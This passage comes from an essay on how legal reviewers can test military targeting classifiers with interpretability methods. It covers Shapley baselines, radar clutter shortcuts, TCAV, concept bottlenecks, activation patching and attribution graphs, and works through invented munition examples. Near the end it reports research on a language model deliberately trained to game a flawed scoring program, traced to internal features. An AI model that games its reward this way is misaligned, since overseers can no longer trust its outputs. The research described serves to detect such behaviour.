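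A reviewer can apply occlusion, LIME and Shapley values to a sealed copy of the model if the copy accepts images the reviewer chooses and returns scores. If it returns only a label, the reviewer can see whether hiding part of an image changes the label, but not how close the label came to changing when it stayed the same.

### A Shapley calculation for the loitering munition

The numbers in this example are again invented. The engineers take one photograph that the munition's classifier correctly labels "military" and divide it into the vehicle's body (B), its shadow (S) and the background (G), which is mostly dirt track. They make eight versions, one for each combination of regions shown or hidden, using flat grey to cover the hidden regions, and record the "military" score for each version.

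| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 |
| S | 0.20 |
| G | 0.40 |
| B and S | 0.60 |
| B and G | 0.85 |
| S and G | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Three parts can appear in six orders. In two of them the background comes first and lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.40. In one it follows the body alone (0.50 to 0.85), in one it follows the shadow alone (0.20 to 0.50), and in two it comes last (0.60 to 0.95). Its Shapley value is the average of these rises:

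φ(G) = (2 × 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.35) / 6 = 0.325

The same calculation gives 0.425 for the body and 0.10 for the shadow. Adding the background's 0.325 gives 0.85, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.95, so the background accounts for 38 percent of the rise.

The reviewer may conclude that, in this photograph and compared with flat grey, the dirt track accounted for much of the model's output. That counts against the claim that the model responds to features of military objectives. The 38 percent figure does not measure how often the model would mislabel farm trucks on dirt, because the engineers have not shown it any farm trucks. To learn that, they would have to run the editing test on farm trucks. One photograph is also weak evidence about the others, so the engineers should repeat the calculation on several hundred and look separately at the ones the model got wrong.

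The eight raw scores are more useful than the three attributions. If the munition treats any score above 0.5 as military, this vehicle would keep its label with the background hidden, because the score is still 0.60. With the body hidden, the track and shadow alone score 0.50, which is right at the threshold. This is worrying because a civilian vehicle parked there could be labelled military, and a reviewer could not work that out from the 38 percent figure. A manufacturer that reports Shapley values has already computed or estimated scores of this kind, so it could provide them with little extra work.

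### The choice of blank image

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all compare the photograph with a baseline that represents missing content, and the engineer has to choose that baseline. In the munition example it was flat grey. If the engineers instead covered the dirt track with a patch of paved road, the four scores with the track hidden would drop to 0.05 for no parts, 0.30 for B, 0.10 for S and 0.40 for both, because paved roads mostly appeared with civilian vehicles in the training data. These figures are invented, like the others in the example. The four scores with the track visible would stay the same. The background's Shapley value would become 0.458 out of a total rise of 0.90, or 51 percent.

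If the engineers covered the track with a different dirt track, the original track's share would probably be close to zero. All of these results could be correct, because an attribution measures the difference between what is in the picture and what replaced it. The relevant comparison for a reviewer concerned about farm trucks is dirt with paving, since civilians drive on both and the camera will never see a vehicle surrounded by flat grey.

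A poorly chosen baseline can also hide a feature completely. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. The Distill article *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the method fails to highlight the black parts of the animal. It also describes a hypothetical medical model whose baseline blood sugar level is zero. A patient with a level of zero would be dying, but the method would give that reading no importance. The article describes weaknesses in other baselines too. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, and random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces the second problem, but the engineer must still choose the kind of noise.

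This matters for military radar images because a vehicle's radar shadow is dark. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) warn in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a US Sandia National Laboratories study, that methods with a black baseline give the shadow no influence over the result. Li and colleagues therefore filled the hidden regions with weak random noise, and the shadow then received 20 to 33 percent of the credit in their eight networks.

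The blank may contain information too. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a standard image classifier pictures of only the blank, and for most of the common blanks it still confidently named an object. None of the blanks they tested removed the information while keeping the picture reasonably similar to the network's training data. They did better with a blank computed from the network itself, but that requires access to the weights. They also found that the choice of blank changes which attribution method scores best on a popular test of faithfulness. The reviewer should at least ask how the model scores the blank. In the munition example, the blank scored 0.10. If it had scored 0.60, only 0.35 would have remained to divide among the parts.

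The outline of the patch also matters, because a grey patch cut to the shape of a tank still shows that shape. Shaya avoided this in the radar experiments by hiding every vehicle in a dataset under a square of the same size. The square was not always in the middle of the civilian vehicle images, so Shaya also trained a network on the square's position alone for that dataset. The network was right 5 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing, so the position revealed very little.

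### What studies of radar images have found

Much of the open evidence on what targeting models rely on comes from the MSTAR radar images. According to Shaya, researchers showed as early as 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter (radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle) that the training and test images shared.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) tested a network that classified 98 percent of the MSTAR test images correctly. Without retraining it, they blacked out one region of the images at a time. Accuracy fell to 65 percent with the shadow hidden, 33 percent with the clutter (the surrounding ground) hidden and 27 percent with the vehicle hidden, so hiding the ground reduced accuracy nearly as much as hiding the vehicle.

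The average hides large differences between vehicle types. The network recognised the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99 percent of the time from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, it was correct 6 percent of the time from the vehicle alone and 70 percent from the clutter alone. A reviewer who saw only the overall accuracy, or heat maps of the ZSU, would have no reason to suspect these differences.

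Some of the drop probably comes from the black patches and not from the missing information. Recognition of the BTR-70 fell from 70 to 29 percent when its shadow was visible along with the clutter, which is hard to explain if the network relied only on the ground. The network also recognised the ZIL, a truck, 97 percent of the time from clutter alone, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that it may default to "ZIL" when its confidence is low. Shaya's networks, by contrast, were trained and tested with the same masks, and did almost as well from the vehicle alone as from whole images. A network that has learned to use the ground as well as the vehicle does badly when the ground is blacked out only in testing.

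A fairer test replaces the ground in the image with other ground. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 percent when the test images had different clutter. This drop of about 40 points is one of the more convincing results on the subject because none of the test images had a blacked-out background.

Li and colleagues calculated the shares of credit for the vehicle, shadow and ground as Shapley values, using eight versions of each image. In one small network, the vehicle's own contribution was negative for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, so replacing the vehicle with noise helped the network give the right answer. Li and colleagues also measured how much more two regions contribute together than the sum of their separate contributions. The vehicle and ground reinforced each other in all eight networks, so part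 of the credit belongs to the combination, and the Shapley formula splits that part by convention.

Newer data and larger models have not removed the problem. On Shaya's set of civilian vehicles, a network that was never shown the vehicles still identified the right type 63 percent of the time when the training and test images came from the same places. Shaya then tested SARATR-X, a network trained on about 180,000 radar images before its training on these vehicles. On complete MSTAR images, SARATR-X and a network first trained on ordinary photographs both scored 99.1 percent. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79 percent and the other network 73 percent. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that SARATR-X learned a lot about terrain from learning to reconstruct radar images. A manufacturer's assurance that its model was trained on a vast amount of radar data is therefore no evidence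 that the model relies on the vehicle.

Developers can try to train a classifier not to rely on the background. *IRASNet* (2024) describes a radar classifier designed to suppress clutter inside the network. Its developers checked the result by comparing Shapley-type attributions for vehicle, shadow and ground, and the ground contributed much less than in competing designs across four kinds of clutter. This is a sensible use of attributions because it compares models using the same method and baseline. However, it does not show whether the classifier works in new places, where Shaya's networks mostly failed even with the background removed.

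Heat maps of radar images are harder to interpret than these regional totals. Bauer and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to six networks that recognise military vehicles, using 400 images and default settings. On one cargo truck, all nine methods marked a bright point at the tip of the vehicle. Elsewhere the maps varied a lot, and no method was clearly the best. Methods of the same type tended to produce similar maps, so if a manufacturer shows that three gradient methods agree, those results are not three independent pieces of evidence. Bauer and colleagues recommend using several types of method and measuring how much of each map falls on the vehicle instead of judging by eye.

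If a network relies on background clutter, its saliency map should highlight the clutter, but researchers sometimes assume that a good map must highlight the vehicle. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) finds that Grad-CAM highlights too wide an area on radar images and sometimes focuses on the background. It attributes this to how radar forms images and proposes a method whose maps fit the target closely. Shaya mentions a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing treated Grad-CAM's highlights as accurate and concluded that a network with 97.6 percent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten MSTAR vehicles. The occlusion results make that conclusion at least plausible, and a method that always outlines the vehicle could hide the reliance on clutter that a reviewer needs to find.

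### Where a model looks and what it uses there

A saliency map marks a location in an image, but it does not show which property of that location influenced the model. If the map highlights the front of a truck, the model may be responding to a gun mount, olive paint, a layer of dust or the sharpness of that part of the picture. The map looks the same in each case, but the consequences for civilians are very different.

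Li and colleagues separated two such properties of the MSTAR clutter, its brightness and its texture. The ground's brightness relative to the vehicle differed consistently between vehicle types, so a network could use it as a clue. They rescaled the ground in each image so that the vehicle was brighter by a random factor between about 3.5 and 5. This removed the clue but left the ground's texture intact. The clutter's share of the credit fell, so brightness had explained part of that share. The share stayed substantial in the networks with the most weights, and Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had also memorised the texture.

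A saliency map that highlights the ground does not always indicate a shortcut. Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, and Belloni and colleagues note that these echoes carry information about the vehicle's height and structure. The echoes are unlikely to explain most of the MSTAR results, because Shaya's network scored 75 percent with a square of 64 pixels hidden and 73 percent with a square of 96, so the useful information extended well away from the vehicle. Aerial photographs raise a similar problem because tanks leave tread marks. A model that responds to the marks is using real evidence of a tank, but they remain after the tank has gone, and bulldozers leave similar ones.

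Some of the clues a model uses have no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain because the tint is everywhere. Shaya found what may be a military equivalent in networks that identify vehicles from radar images. The networks learned 30 vehicle types from images taken at two downward angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and another ten types from images at 15 degrees only. When tested at 60 degrees, they recognised the ten types 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for networks trained without any 60-degree images. They assigned about 90 percent of the images of these ten types to one of the other 30, where random guessing would have produced 75 percent. Shaya interprets this to mean that the networks treated the general look of a steep image as a sign that the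 vehicle was one of the 30. A heat map of one of these errors might well have highlighted the vehicle and seemed reasonable.

Engineers can find out which property of a highlighted region affects the score by changing one property and leaving the rest of the picture alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they digitally remove the gun barrel from the vehicle in the photograph that scored 0.95, and the score drops to 0.93. They then restore the barrel and repaint the olive body white, and the score drops to 0.55. Much of the credit that the Shapley calculation gave to the vehicle's body seems to have been for its paint. The reviewer would have to assume that the weapon is likely to target former army trucks that still have their old colour, even though the vehicle was the brightest part of the heat map.

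## Using explanations built on human concepts

The repainting test was useful because the engineers tested a property that has a name. Concept-based explanations test such properties systematically, for example by measuring how much the label "military" depends on "mounted gun" or "red cross emblem". This suits legal work because the rules a reviewer applies concern emblems, weapons and surrender. A lawyer can do little with an explanation that only highlights a patch of a truck's roof, but will see at once what is wrong if a red cross has no effect on the model's label.

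Engineers can test a trained network for a concept, or build a model that must predict concepts before it predicts a label.

### Testing a finished network for a concept

The best-known test is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Its users define a concept by collecting examples, so it need not be one that the developer used in training. For "mounted gun", the engineers would go through these steps:

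1. They collect aerial photographs of vehicles with mounted guns, and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 images per concept, while *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60.
2. They run all the photographs through the network and save the numbers that one layer produces, called activations. If the layer produces 500 numbers, each photograph becomes a point in a space with 500 dimensions.
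3. They fit a flat boundary that separates the gun photographs from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector, v, is an arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the gun side.
4. For each photograph x of a military vehicle, they compute how the "military" score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the arrow: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) stands for the activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score.
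5. They count the photographs in which the score would rise. The TCAV score is the share of military photographs with S(x) > 0.
6. They repeat the procedure with new random photographs and check that the result is stable and differs from what meaningless concepts produce.

The last step is essential because any collection of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues typically did 500 runs and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used 20 runs per concept and compared them with 20 runs that used random images instead.

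Suppose (these numbers are invented) that "mounted gun" scores 0.91 on average and random sets score 0.52. This supports the claim that the classifier responds to features of military objectives. The red cross emblem marks protected ambulances, so it should lower the "military" score, and its TCAV score over photographs of ambulances should be close to 0. A score of 0.49 would mean that the test had found no sign that the emblem affects the label.

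Even a TCAV score of 0 would not show that the emblem protects ambulances, because TCAV counts only the direction of each change, not its size. The emblem might lower each image's score by too little to change any ambulance's label. The engineers should therefore also paint the emblem onto vehicles in the photographs and see whether the labels change. TCAV is more useful than this test for summarising a whole class of images, and for concepts that are hard to paint in or out, such as "part of a convoy". Like Grad-CAM, it needs gradients from inside the network.

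Some evidence suggests that the method works. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how reliable the captions were. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged the same thing from saliency maps, they picked the more important clue 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But separating a caption from a cab is much easier than separating a gun from the army truck that carries it.

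### How the examples change the answer

If nearly all the gun photographs show olive vehicles and the random ones do not, the boundary in step 3 may separate olive from other colours. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score then includes the contribution of other concepts that tend to appear with it. The engineers can reduce the problem by adding white pick-ups with guns to the examples and olive trucks without guns to the comparison set.

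Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* that the choice of examples strongly affects the explanation. They computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, using two collections of labelled photographs. Most vectors detected their concept well in their own collection, but the average similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was 0.078, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With a simpler concept method, the label "hockey arena" depended on "grandstand" and "ice rink" according to one collection and on "plaything" and "road" according to the other.

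Some of this variation is chance, and more data will reduce it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of random examples. But more examples do not help if they are the wrong kind. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that somebody can manipulate the result through the choice of non-concept images, which usually receives little scrutiny. A manufacturer that picks both the concept and non-concept images has a lot of control over the finding, so the reviewer's staff should pick them instead. The staff should also test several layers, as Nicolson and colleagues recommend, because vectors from different layers can affect the output differently.

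A concept can also be harder to recognise than the label it is supposed to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that "bathroom" was easier for a network to learn than any of the five concepts that explained it, which included "toilet" and "shower". The network is therefore unlikely to have identified the room by first recognising the toilet. In aerial photographs, a gun barrel may be only two or three pixels wide, so a high TCAV score for "mounted gun" would suggest that the concept vector had captured something larger, such as the type of vehicle. TCAV also cannot detect concepts that nobody thought to test. Sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, are meant to fill this gap.

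### Models that name the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The concept stage turns the image into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and the label stage computes the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to convert an ordinary network into such a model by resizing a layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to match the labels for its concept.

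Suppose the munition had a bottleneck classifier with these invented weights: it starts at −2.5 points, adds 3 for a mounted gun, 2 for tracks and 1 for olive paint, and subtracts 5 for a red cross emblem. It classifies any vehicle with a total above zero as "military". An armed pick-up truck gets 0.5 and becomes a target, while an unarmed olive farm truck gets −1.5. A tracked olive ambulance gets −4.5 if the concept stage detects the emblem and 0.5 if it doesn't. A lawyer can read this rule and challenge it. Testers can also see that they need to measure how reliably the model detects emblems from the air, because the ambulance's safety depends on it.

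People can also overwrite a concept score and see whether the label changes. Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of the wrong concepts by hand improved accuracy substantially. An investigator could use this method after a strike to find out whether the model would still have labelled the vehicle a target if it had detected the emblem, though nobody will do this while a munition is circling.

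Prototype networks explain a label by comparison. ProtoPNet, on which many later designs build, compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, so its explanation might be that a turret in the new image resembles one in a training image. But the network measures this resemblance between its own internal values, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that two images can be close by that measure without sharing anything a person would recognise. Even a sensible match doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture produced it, according to the review *This looks like what?* (2025), so a legal reviewer still can't tell whether the network relied on the turret's shape or its olive paint. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) used measurements instead of hand-picked examples and found the existing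 networks "not sufficiently interpretable".

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations agree with the model 90 percent of the time, users cannot tell which 10 percent to ignore. An explanation may also agree with the model for the wrong reasons. For example, a simple formula that includes race might predict the outputs of a criminal risk score that never uses race, because race correlates with age and criminal history.

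Rudin's criticism applies most strongly to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's formula does. It applies less to experiments on the model itself. If the label changes when engineers replace a dirt track with a road, they have observed the model directly rather than through an imitation that could be inaccurate. A reviewer can therefore accept most of Rudin's criticism and still use such tests.

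Rudin calls the common objection that interpretable models are less accurate a myth, and says a well-known DARPA chart of the trade-off had no data behind it. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful data. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. A three-rule model also predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial product with more than 130 inputs. Images are harder. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains there, but expects that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

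Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models graded knee X-rays slightly better than a standard network but were less accurate at identifying 200 bird species. The standard network was wrong about the birds 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.9 percent for a bottleneck with both stages trained together and about 24 percent for bottlenecks with separately trained stages. In the earlier munition example, each extra percentage point of error on civilian vehicles would mean about ten more wrongly flagged out of 980. That is a serious drawback, although a reviewer might accept it if the errors became predictable enough to avoid through conditions of use.

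Rudin suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make the seller report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It would fit easily into a weapons contract, and the reviewer would then know how much more accurate the black box is, if at all.

Another reply is that whoever chooses the concepts in a bottleneck model decides what the label can legitimately depend on. Rudin concedes that interpretable models need expertise in the subject. If the list of concepts leaves out "red cross emblem", the label stage has no proper way to mark an ambulance as protected, so lawyers should see the list before training starts. They may also need help understanding the concepts. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues,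 2025) describes a radar classifier that bases its reasoning on scattering centres, which are components of the radar echo with a clear physical meaning. This explanation suits radar engineers, but somebody would still have to work out which components belong to a gun.

### When a concept's name is wrong

Rudin is right that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the label stage. But a concept is a number that people have named, and the number may contain information that the name doesn't describe, which is called leakage. The munition's model might give "olive paint" a score of 0.78 on dirt tracks and 0.71 on paved roads, and the label stage could learn to use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the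 concept "young" because the team helps predict "male".

The effect can be large. *ELUDE* (2022) describes an attempt to reproduce the bird model's outputs from the birds' labelled attributes. This should have worked well if the model's concepts matched their names, but it explained only 29.4 percent of the outputs. Noisy attribute labels may account for part of the gap. On average, two of the model's ten most important attributes for a species were also in the reconstruction's top ten.

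In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) measured leakage by removing irrelevant concepts and checking how much accuracy fell. A standard bottleneck model for everyday pictures used 13 clearly irrelevant concepts, such as "horse's foot" as evidence for a frog. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 96.4 to 85.1 percent. Their own model, which fits a curve to each concept instead of multiplying it by a fixed weight, used five irrelevant concepts and lost about one point without them.

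Restricting each concept to yes or no leaves less room for extra information, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with much lower accuracy. Developers are therefore tempted to add a side channel that passes information from the image straight to the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing such a channel can substantially reduce performance. A model with a side channel can still have a low leakage score. In the comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The reviewer can check for this by deliberately entering wrong concept values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses this kind of test because a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less when they change.

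Concept scores can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of birds and measured how much the concept scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the part that a concept describes changed its score by an average of 0.113, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. The model still predicted the colour of a tail it could not detect, apparently from the head and body.

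The training labels probably encouraged this. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the same bird data by giving every bird of a species the same attributes, so a model that recognised the species could predict the tail's attributes correctly without using the tail. A weapons developer might do the same and mark every photograph of a certain type of truck "mounted gun" because most trucks of that type have one. The classifier would then report a gun on an unarmed truck and list the gun as the reason for attacking. Labelling the concepts in each photograph individually would be slower but much safer.

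### Concepts from vision-language models

Many recent designs avoid hand labelling by using a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text, to score how closely a picture matches a phrase such as "markings and lanes for traffic". Bénard and colleagues, some of whom work for the defence company Thales, tried this on xView, a public set of overhead images. They wrote 73 concepts with the help of a language model and used them to reproduce the decisions of an existing detector that sorts objects into vehicles, aircraft and vessels. With about five concepts per class, their model agreed with the detector 90 percent of the time, against 67 percent for a simple weighted sum. With ten concepts, the figures were 93 and 88 percent.

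Keeping the number of concepts small is sensible. In a study of 125 people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that participants recognised 72 percent of the concepts present in a picture when given a list of eight, and 57 percent when given a list of 32.

In one of the xView explanations, the model labelled a car "vehicle" mainly because of the surrounding road and a "white blurry shape on darker background". This may be an accurate account of a decision about a few pixels, and it would show a reviewer that the surroundings affect the label. But nothing in it could distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one, which is a harder task than the one in the experiment. If a manufacturer used the concept model only to explain the detector, Rudin's objection about the remaining 10 percent would still apply. Letting the concept model choose the label would remove that objection, but the concept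 scores would still come from a large opaque network.

Those scores are not always reliable. The weighted-sum version counted "aquatic wildlife and marine habitats" as evidence for a forest in satellite images, possibly because forests and water are both blue-green. When Raman and colleagues tested a bird model of this type, hiding the relevant part changed the concept scores by 0.053, and hiding an irrelevant part changed them by 0.052.

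*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead bases the label only on a written caption. Adding one correct concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong, which shows that the words affect the label. But the test was generous, because the added concept was the one most strongly associated with the right answer.

### Legal categories with no fixed appearance

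All these methods assume that a concept has a recognisable look. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) requires examples of a concept to resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. The red cross emblem meets this requirement easily because it is designed to be visible and uniform. Surrender is more difficult. A camera can record a white flag or raised hands, but IHL also protects fighters who are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and from above they may look like soldiers lying in wait.

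Direct participation in hostilities probably has no stable visual concept. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that one condition for direct participation is a direct causal link between the person's act and the resulting harm. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and a woman on a roof with a phone may be directing mortar fire or looking for a signal. Participants need not resemble one another, and any of them may look exactly like a protected civilian. The time limit adds to the difficulty, because a person can look the same before, during and after taking part.

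TCAV would still return a number for "direct participation". If most of the example photographs happened to show men with rifles, the vector would mean roughly "man with rifle", and it could easily pass the comparison with random images. In a region where shepherds and shop guards carry rifles, that vector would not distinguish them from people participating directly in hostilities. A bottleneck model with "direct participation" on its list would have the same defect, and an operator might mistake its output for a legal finding. The list should contain only things that a camera can record, such as "rifle" or "person digging beside a road". Someone who knows what happened before the picture was taken should decide whether they amount to direct participation.

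## Examining the model's internal workings

Nobody will collect the photographs needed to test for tyre ruts as a concept unless someone suspects that the munition's classifier responds to them. Mechanistic interpretability starts with the network rather than a suspected concept. Engineers propose an account of the computation inside the network, then change an internal component and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They might claim, for example, that a particular pattern of numbers represents bare earth and that strengthening it raises the "military" score. An experiment could show that claim to be false, and this alone makes it better evidence than a heat map that happens to look sensible.

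All of this requires the weights. A sealed copy of the model that returns only scores is not enough.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the single number it passes on. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "bare earth" or "long thin object". A circuit is a set of features and connecting weights that together perform one part of the computation. In the munition's classifier, one circuit might combine "long thin object" with "turret" to get "tank", while another might connect "bare earth" directly to "military".

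Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes circuits harder to read than if each neuron represented one feature. For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

Two neurons can store three features this way. The first feature might produce the activations (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's own pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer reads only the first feature. If the second and third are both present, the total for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their activations cancel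 out and the next layer reads nothing.

The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. Gun barrels and red cross emblems rarely do, so a network could in principle store them this way and then misread the occasional vehicle that has both. An engineer who examined only the first neuron would see it respond to all three features and might give up on interpreting it.

### Testing a terrain feature with activation patching

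Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. A reviewer's expert could use it to test whether a "terrain" feature causes the model to apply the label "military vehicle".

1. The expert takes a photograph of a farm truck on a paved road, which scores 0.15 for "military", and edits it to put the truck on a dirt track. The edited photograph scores 0.70, above the munition's threshold of 0.5.
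2. The expert runs both photographs through the network and saves one layer's activations, **a** for the road and **b** for the dirt.
3. The expert finds a direction **v** that represents terrain, for instance a concept activation vector fitted to pictures of dirt and paving.
4. The expert runs the road photograph again but replaces **a** with **a** + [(**b** − **a**) · **v**] **v**, where **v** has length 1. The activations now contain as much "terrain" as the dirt photograph's and are otherwise unchanged. The later layers run as usual.
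5. The score rises from 0.15 to 0.59. Copying all of **b** would have raised it by 0.55, so the terrain direction alone has produced 0.44 / 0.55, or 80 percent, of the effect.
6. The expert then does the reverse, starting from the dirt photograph and patching in the road's amount of terrain. The score falls from 0.70 to 0.48, which is only 40 percent of the way back.

Step 5 shows that the terrain feature is enough to make the model classify this farm truck as a target. Step 6 shows that something else in the dirt photograph, possibly dust on the wheels or a flaw in the editing, still raises the score a lot when the terrain feature is gone. An expert who stopped at step 5 would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

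One pair of photographs is weak evidence, so the expert should repeat the test on several hundred pairs. As controls, the expert should also patch between photographs of two different paved roads, which ought to change almost nothing, and patch in random directions of the same size. Activations that never occur naturally can disturb any network, so without these controls the expert might mistake a general disturbance for an effect of terrain.

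The earlier editing test already showed whether a dirt track can change the label, and it takes less work than patching. Patching is still worth doing because it identifies the terrain direction, which lets the expert search thousands of photographs for others that activate it strongly. If photographs of dry riverbeds and building sites do, the reviewer has two kinds of place to test that nobody had thought of.

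### Sparse autoencoders

A concept vector needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that looks for features in the first one without any labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the papers that introduced the method to language models. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies it to a network trained on brain recordings and sets out the usual form:

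z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of activations from one layer, and z is a longer list in which each entry is the strength of one candidate feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts the W and b terms to make the rebuilding error as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Because there are more features than activations, the autoencoder could do this by copying its input, so the engineers also force most of z to be zero. *Beyond Black Boxes* keeps only the k largest entries of z for each input. The other common way is to add a penalty, λ Σ zᵢ, to the loss. For the munition, x might have 500 entries and z might have 4,000, of which 20 may be nonzero for any one photograph (these figures are invented).

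The autoencoder has only 20 entries to describe each photograph, so it does best if each entry stands for a pattern that recurs often. If the classifier stores "bare earth" as a direction, one column of W_dec should end up pointing that way. The engineers then look at the photographs that activate each entry most and give the entry a name. Naming is a matter of judgement, and the loss does not reward features that people can name or that the classifier uses.

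### Attribution graphs

Knowing the features does not reveal how they combine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) is the most ambitious published attempt to find out. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features have to reproduce what the neurons compute.

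For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the result as a graph. They deleted the minor contributions and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Wherever the replacement model differed from the real one, they added an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They did not explain how the model's attention layers select the words they move information between.

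When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answers Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence.

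Another experiment is closer to what a weapons reviewer would want. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to get high scores from a flawed scoring program, for example by ending poems with a verse about the task. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represented the program's flaws. Suppressing them cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. In answers about law schools, it cut irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42 to 6 percent. This shows that engineers can sometimes trace an unwanted habit to particular components, although Lindsey and colleagues knew which habit to look for because it had been trained into the model deliberately.

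Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also warn that the way they performed some interventions guaranteed agreement with the graph, and they regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. A reviewer shown a graph of the munition's classifier should therefore ask whether the interventions changed the label, and for how many photographs the engineers tried and failed to produce a graph.

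### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

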